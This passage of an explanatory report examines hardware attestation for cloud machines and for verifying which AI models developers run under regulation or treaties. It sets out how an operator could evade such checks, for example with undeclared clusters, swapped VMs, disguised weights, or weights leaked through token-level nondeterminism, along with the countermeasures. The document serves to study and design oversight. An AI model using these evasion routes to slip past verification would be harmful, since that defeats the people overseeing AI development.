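Intel has proposed a version that any owner could use. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a scheme in which the owner, or someone acting for it, signs a statement that a machine with a certain identity belongs to the owner. The verifier compares this identity with the one in the quote. Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking these statements. The statements last five years by default, and the design has no built-in way to revoke an individual statement, so the draft recommends that issuers choose shorter periods. AMD has a narrower equivalent, in which it certifies a signing key for a registered cloud provider.

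Rezabek and colleagues built *Data Center Execution Assurance* on Google's bare-metal Intel machines. The design uses a second root of trust, a TPM with a certificate from the provider. The TPM signs its own measurements, and the verifier checks that they match those in the TDX quote. On bare metal, the design also checks the hypervisor, which Intel's proposal doesn't do. It can't yet support SEV-SNP, which has no runtime registers. The TPM gives attackers another possible target and adds some delay. Sakurai cites about 0.55 seconds for a quote from a physical TPM.

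All of these can go out of date. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that a dishonest operator could take an endorsed machine out of the data centre, and it would keep passing attestation until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory. A five-year statement could leave plenty of time for an attack. Network-delay measurements could give some independent evidence of the server's location, but not of who has physical access to it.

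### Who should sign

In most of these schemes the cloud provider vouches for itself, which doesn't help a customer who suspects the provider.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of mostly blockchain companies, tries to spread the trust among its members, who inspect servers and record which chips are in which facility. zkVerify (2025), a member, says that several members check and sign each entry and that no single member can change the registry. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* calls the inspections ceremonies. They are slow, and the Ritual essay found that this level, which relies on human witnesses, was the only one in operation and that the public had no way to search the registry. Phala, whose software was one of TEE.fail's targets, says its users can "detect and revoke compromised or relocated hardware immediately". An inspection can't support that claim, because it shows only where a server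 was on the day of the visit.

TEE Anchor lets any organisation vouch for machines without a shared registry. The organisation reads each chip's identifier from evidence certified by the maker, then signs a certificate containing that identifier. A verifier does the normal attestation, then checks that the identifier in the evidence matches the one in the certificate. The organisation can revoke its certificate without waiting for the chip maker. In prototype tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware and also worked with evidence from AMD processors and an emulated Arm system.

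Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, and makes the organisation responsible for guarding those machines and buying hardware that hasn't been tampered with. The value of a certificate therefore depends on how far the signer can be trusted. One from our company's cloud provider would add little to what Google's registry already provides. One from an independent firm that controlled the cages and watched every repair would add much more, though the company would then have to trust that firm's staff. Sakurai also argues that the scheme would reduce relay attacks on attested TLS, but this assumes that keys leak only through physical attacks.

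| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | What the customer still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Google's registry | Google | Google's records and physical security |
| Intel's ownership statements | The owner or its agent | The signer, and that the machine hasn't moved |
| AMD's provider keys | AMD and the provider | Both companies |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The provider, through a TPM | The provider's certificates and the TPM |
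| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several members | Their inspections, and that nothing has changed since |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Its guards, staff and purchasing |

### Seals and new chips

A tamper-evident enclosure could show whether someone had opened a server after an inspection. Sakurai says the Proof of Cloud Alliance's methods include radio tags that reveal tampering. A seal works only if someone other than the suspected operator examines it, or if a sensor reports over a channel that the operator can't fake. Some devices that store valuable keys erase them when somebody opens the case, which would protect secrets even if no inspector came.

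Both are awkward for AI servers, which need frequent repairs, because replacing any tray would break a seal. A trusted person would then have to inspect the new part and reseal the machine on site. The customer would also have to trust that the seal is hard to copy and that nobody altered the server before the first inspection.

New processors could restore encryption that changes with every write, but as of 2026 Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for them. Customers would still have to trust the maker's keys and factory. The Trustless TEE Initiative aims to reduce that trust with open chip designs, methods for inspecting finished chips, and keys derived from tiny physical differences in the silicon instead of a stored secret. The Ritual essay describes the key-generating chip alone as a four-year programme. Even then, somebody would have to confirm that the chip in the server matches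 the published design.

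## Attestation as a check on what AI developers run

So far our company has been asking for evidence. Suppose it now owns a data centre, and a regulator wants to know which AI models it trains and runs there. The regulator could request from the company's machines the same signed evidence that a cloud customer gets. Several research groups have proposed this as a way to check compliance with AI rules, including future agreements between rival states.

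Demand for ways to check what AI developers run is growing. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026). The next month, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The statement doesn't mention attestation or any other specific tool.

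A regulator would use the same hardware as a cloud customer, but in a very different situation:

| | Cloud customer | Regulator or rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Main suspect | The provider and its staff | The machines' owner, and perhaps its government |
| Physical access | The provider, which would lose business if caught cheating | The suspect, perhaps with a state's laboratories and budget |
| Author of the software | Mostly the customer | The suspect |
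| Chip maker | One that the customer chose to trust | Possibly a company from the other side, or the suspect itself |
| What the check has to show | One program is running unaltered | No forbidden program is running anywhere |
| A machine that sends no evidence | Gets no key, so it can't do the job | Carries on working |

A cloud customer can ignore any machine that doesn't pass attestation, because the customer holds a secret that the server needs. A regulator usually can't withhold anything the machines need, so it has to find the ones that never sent any evidence, and attestation can't help with that.

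A developer that owns the hardware also has unlimited time with it, and could repeat the TEE.fail attack in its own building with nobody to stop it.

Attestation also requires inspectors to trust the chip maker. In an agreement between the US and China, Chinese inspectors would have to accept evidence that depends on the keys of American companies such as NVIDIA and Intel, and American inspectors might have to accept evidence that depends on Huawei's. Gloria Z thinks relying only on makers from one country is probably unacceptable. If Google ran its models on its own TPUs, the evidence about those models would depend on Google's own keys.

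### A cluster that runs only approved inference

Suppose our company has 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers, eight to a server, and declares that they run nothing but one approved inference program. The regulator's experts have reviewed the program, rebuilt it from source and stored its measurement. The regulator then sends every server a nonce, and each server returns evidence about a confidential VM and its eight GPUs.

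If all 1,250 results pass and nobody has stolen a signing key, the regulator knows that each VM started the approved program on a genuine processor. It also knows that measured software in each VM found eight genuine GPUs with approved firmware. The company therefore can't have removed a safety filter from the program in those VMs before they started. But it could still break its declaration in several ways:

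| What the company does | Why every check still passes | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model in a second data centre that it never declared | Those machines send no evidence | Chip sales records, intelligence, whistleblowers |
| Keeps 50 extra servers in the same building | The regulator asks only the servers on its list | Inspectors who count the chips |
| Stops the approved VMs at night and runs something else | The VMs pass again when they restart | Proof that each VM has run without a break |
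| Gives the approved program forbidden inputs | The program's hash stays the same | Filters and logs inside the measured program |
| Loads different model weights | The measurements never included the weights | A hash of the weights in the evidence |

The last gap is the easiest to close, since a measured program can hash the weights before it loads them. The regulator would then have to approve each new version of the model. It would also need to test the model, because a hash doesn't show what a model can do.

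Forbidden inputs are harder to deal with. The approved program could be used to help design a weapon, write training data for another model, or run the company's own AI research, which matters if the aim is to slow that research. A regulator that only wanted to prevent large training runs might accept these uses. A regulator that wanted to prevent them would need the program itself to screen requests and record what it was used for, and the screening would have to work on requests that the company had designed to get past it.

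Evidence covers one VM, and the host can start another without the regulator knowing. Gloria Z calls this problem "the gaping hole in this plan", and the night-time swap is one form of it. On our company's servers, a second VM would have no GPU until the first one stopped, because a confidential VM with several GPUs has to take all the GPUs in the server. If each VM had only one GPU, an approved VM and a forbidden one could run at the same time.

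Even a small hidden share of a large cluster adds up. Gloria Z takes 10,000 GPUs that each do 10^15 operations a second and supposes that 1% of this capacity goes to undeclared work:

0.01 × 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations a second

10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

The target of 10^24 operations is the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. At half the speed, which may be more realistic for training, the company would need about eight months. A regulator enforcing this threshold would therefore have to account for more than 99% of what the cluster does.

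### Certificates for each workload

Ordinary evidence identifies the software that started. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that AI chips also sign *workload certificates*, which describe the jobs the chips have done. A certificate could state, for example, that a certain model came from certain code and training data, or that a certain model wrote a certain text. It would work roughly like this:

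1. The company loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference, and which parts of memory will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data.
2. System software on the machines compares the declaration with the code and with what happens in memory. During training, for instance, GPUs repeatedly combine their results to update the weights, so data that moves in this way probably belongs to a model in training.
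3. The same software checks whether the model, data and code meet the rules, or records enough for somebody to check later.
4. The machine signs the result with a key that the company can't read.

The second step is the hardest because the company wrote the job and may have disguised it, perhaps by hiding the weights of a forbidden model inside output that looks harmless. Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an open research problem. Workload certificates exist only in a limited, open-source version.

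The company also mustn't be able to hide a certificate or avoid making one. Baker and colleagues suggest four ways to prevent this:

- A chip keeps a count of its certificates in storage that can only count upwards. If the count is 412 and the company hands over 411, one is missing.
- The regulator gives each machine a password at start-up, which the machine keeps only in memory. If it can return the password a month later, nobody has restarted it in the meantime. This would expose the night-time swap.
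- Each certificate states how much computing the job used, and the regulator compares the total with what the cluster could have done.
- Chips slow down unless the regulator confirms that it has received their certificates.

For our company's cluster, the third method starts from 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. To rule out hidden use of 1% of those hours, the certificates would have to account for all but 72,000 of them. An inference service probably has far more idle GPU-hours than that, because it needs spare capacity for busy periods, so the company would also have to prove that the GPUs were idle during those hours.

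The fourth method lets the regulator withhold confirmations, much as a cloud customer can withhold a key. Whoever controls the confirmations could abuse them to shut down another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, or letting the regulator see requests for permission without being able to refuse them.

All four methods require software that the owner can't remove unnoticed. Today's GPUs don't provide this. The host's administrator can switch an NVIDIA GPU's confidential mode on or off, and the GPU works normally with it off. This suits a cloud customer, who will refuse to send a key to a GPU with the mode off, but the regulator needs every GPU to stay in the scheme.

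### Six layers, one of them in the chip

Baker and colleagues don't propose relying on chips alone. They describe six layers of verification and argue that a full version of any one of them could check compliance by itself:

| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Chips may be insecure, and replacing them is expensive |
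| Network taps | Devices copy traffic between chips for comparison with declared work | Hard to build and install; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard a cluster is working, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
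| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for violations themselves | Hard for third parties to check |

The chip layer offers the most detailed view of a computation, because verifiers using the other layers have to infer it from outside. However, Baker and colleagues say the security of current and upcoming AI chips is unlikely to be robust. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies from Intel and AMD. If a flaw is in the hardware, the owner may have to replace the chips, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

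If one side doesn't trust the chip's designer, inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips and use an electron microscope to compare each layer with the design. This destroys the sampled chips, and the inspectors would still have to check the design itself for backdoors. Both sides could also work out the firmware's reference values together instead of accepting the manufacturer's.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible way around each problem they identified, but they expect the technical layers to remain open to cheating until substantial research and development is done. The layers that rely on people could start sooner.

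### How long it might take

The most optimistic of the main surveys is *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025. It rates types of agreement by whether states could verify them at the time and after five years of serious effort. It concludes that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources. They could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years. Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would be hard to verify even then.

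This is a fairly strong claim, because Harack and colleagues assumed that developers could train large models across many small data centres, and that the rules would cover secret military work. Their two designs share most steps. The developer's machines produce *commitments*, which are hashes of the code, weights and data they used. The developer later takes some of the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data matches the hashes and run the agreed tests, and only the results leave the building.

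In the first design, the commitments come from confidential computing features that some AI chips already have, so states could introduce this design quickly for part of the world's AI hardware. In the second, the commitments come from new devices in the network. Harack and colleagues estimate that building and deploying these devices might take as little as several months. New features inside AI chips would take years to reach a meaningful share of the hardware in use.

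Both designs also require the two sides to inspect the hardware together and monitor it continuously to prevent physical attacks. Such a scheme would therefore still need inspectors in the developer's building, although they wouldn't have to see the developer's code or weights.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey for MIRI, describe a narrower use for TEEs. If one government wants to test another's model, a TEE could run test code that both have approved without revealing either side's secrets to the other, and a hash could show that the tested model is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of this soon, but doubted that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

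Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the mechanisms they studied need years of development, but that inspectors can often do the same job if a government lets them in. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras right away. To find undeclared clusters, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and a developer could spread one training run over many sites.

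One of their ideas, which would suit our company's declaration particularly well, is for inspectors to limit the connections between groups of GPUs. A group of 128 might have fast links inside it but a very slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the data that GPUs exchange when they train a large model together. The inspectors would have to watch the cables, but they wouldn't need to see the company's code or trust a key in a chip. They would learn less than from a workload certificate, since the limit wouldn't show which model the company runs or what people ask it.

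The three surveys agree that inspectors and other people could start work well before the technical methods are reliable. The surveys aren't fully independent, though, because the Oxford report shares one author with each of the other two.

### Starting from private AI services

Gloria Z, in an essay for a MIRI fellowship, argues that regulators could build on services like Apple's and Meta's. An auditor could make the same check as a user's phone, but on every server in the service. The regulator could then require the measured program to filter dangerous requests, check that a user has permission for certain features, and add a summary of each run to a transparency log. The auditor would not need to read anyone's conversations.

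The main advantage of attestation is that companies already have to pay for finding unmeasured inputs, publishing code and fixing flaws in TEEs, because their customers want privacy. A cryptographic proof that a certain model produced an answer would avoid the need for trusted chips, but according to Gloria Z, generating one makes inference several orders of magnitude slower.

The essay's main reservation is that outsiders can't audit the hardware. Anyone can rebuild open-source software and compare the hash, but nobody can check a finished chip this way. If a manufacturer lets an auditor into its factory, everybody else has to trust the auditor. Gloria Z sees some progress in open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, but lists trust in the makers' keys among the problems without a settled solution.

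The commercial argument also has limits, which the essay partly acknowledges. A company gains little from protecting its service against a hostile state. Its customers want to know that nobody reads their messages, but they have no reason to ask whether the company is training another model in a different building. Market demand may therefore produce good evidence about declared services, but it will do little to reveal undeclared ones.

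For known data centres, Gloria Z suggests combining attestation with other checks. An auditor could have a GPU run a quick calculation with the weights it is supposed to hold. If the weights weren't in the GPU's memory, the answer would arrive late. Auditors could also rerun random samples of the declared work and check whether the cluster's power use is consistent with it. The chip's performance counters might help too, but NVIDIA turns them off in confidential mode.

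### Recording traffic instead of trusting chips

Another way around the chip maker is to record what enters and leaves the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway device for this purpose. In our company's data centre, it would work like this:

1. Every cable between the GPUs and the outside world passes through a gateway.
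2. The gateway overwrites parts of each message's header where the company could hide information. Where the new values have to be random, the company and the regulator generate them together, so that neither controls them. The gateway also sends messages on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a signal.
3. A processor that the regulator trusts hashes the contents of the messages and sends only the hashes to the regulator.
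4. An optical splitter, a passive component with no software, gives the company a copy of everything the regulator receives. The company can confirm that it consists only of correct hashes.
5. The company stores the original data. Later, the regulator picks some of the hashes, and the company has to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation.

The company and the regulator each rely on their own processors and watch the other's through splitters, so neither has to trust a chip the other supplied.

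The regulator only has to check a small sample. If the company misreports one record in a thousand, the chance that 3,200 random checks find at least one false record is

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96%,

however large the cluster is.

The weakest point is the text that the model writes. GPUs can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, which occasionally changes a word, so the secure facility has to tolerate small differences. The company could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate the effect for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each write 2,000 tokens a second:

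200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second.

At that rate, a 1 TB model could leak in under three days, or in about 46 days from our company's 10,000 GPUs. Both figures assume that the cluster is fully busy and that the company controls every answer. Software that gives identical results on every run would remove most of the problem. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released such software for one of its large models in 2026.

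The gateway would make it hard for the company to get the results of forbidden work out of the data centre, but it wouldn't prevent the work itself. A short result, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, could still get out. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the company had no other way to send data, such as a hidden radio link. The design doesn't address undeclared clusters. Cankaya and colleagues haven't built the device yet, but they estimate that a demonstration would take a small team of engineers a few months.

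The secure facility still needs computers that both sides can rely on. Cankaya and colleagues point to related work in which the facility uses confidential computing and attestation. The neutral data centre in the Oxford report could do the same. Attestation seems much more promising there than in the developer's own building, because there would be far fewer machines and both sides could guard them.

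### Pilots and laws so far

The closest thing to a pilot is a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Baker and colleagues report that the institute used confidential computing to run AI safety evaluations without exposing confidential information. Scher and Thiergart had this use in mind for TEEs. The institute did not test whether a government can find out what else a developer runs.

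No law from 2025 or 2026 appears to require developers to prove with hardware evidence what their machines run. The closest measure is the proposed US Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment. The mechanism would help show whether somebody has diverted the chips.

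The chip-tracking mechanism could be a facility inspection, a company attestation or a signal that reveals the chip's location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). "Attestation" here means a company's statement, not a signed measurement. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the requirements.

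Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the Act calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive. In early December 2026 the House's annual defence bill included the Act, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

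If the US government chose location signals, each chip would probably have to sign its replies with a private key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A working system could help regulators find exported chips in undeclared clusters, but it wouldn't show what those chips were running.
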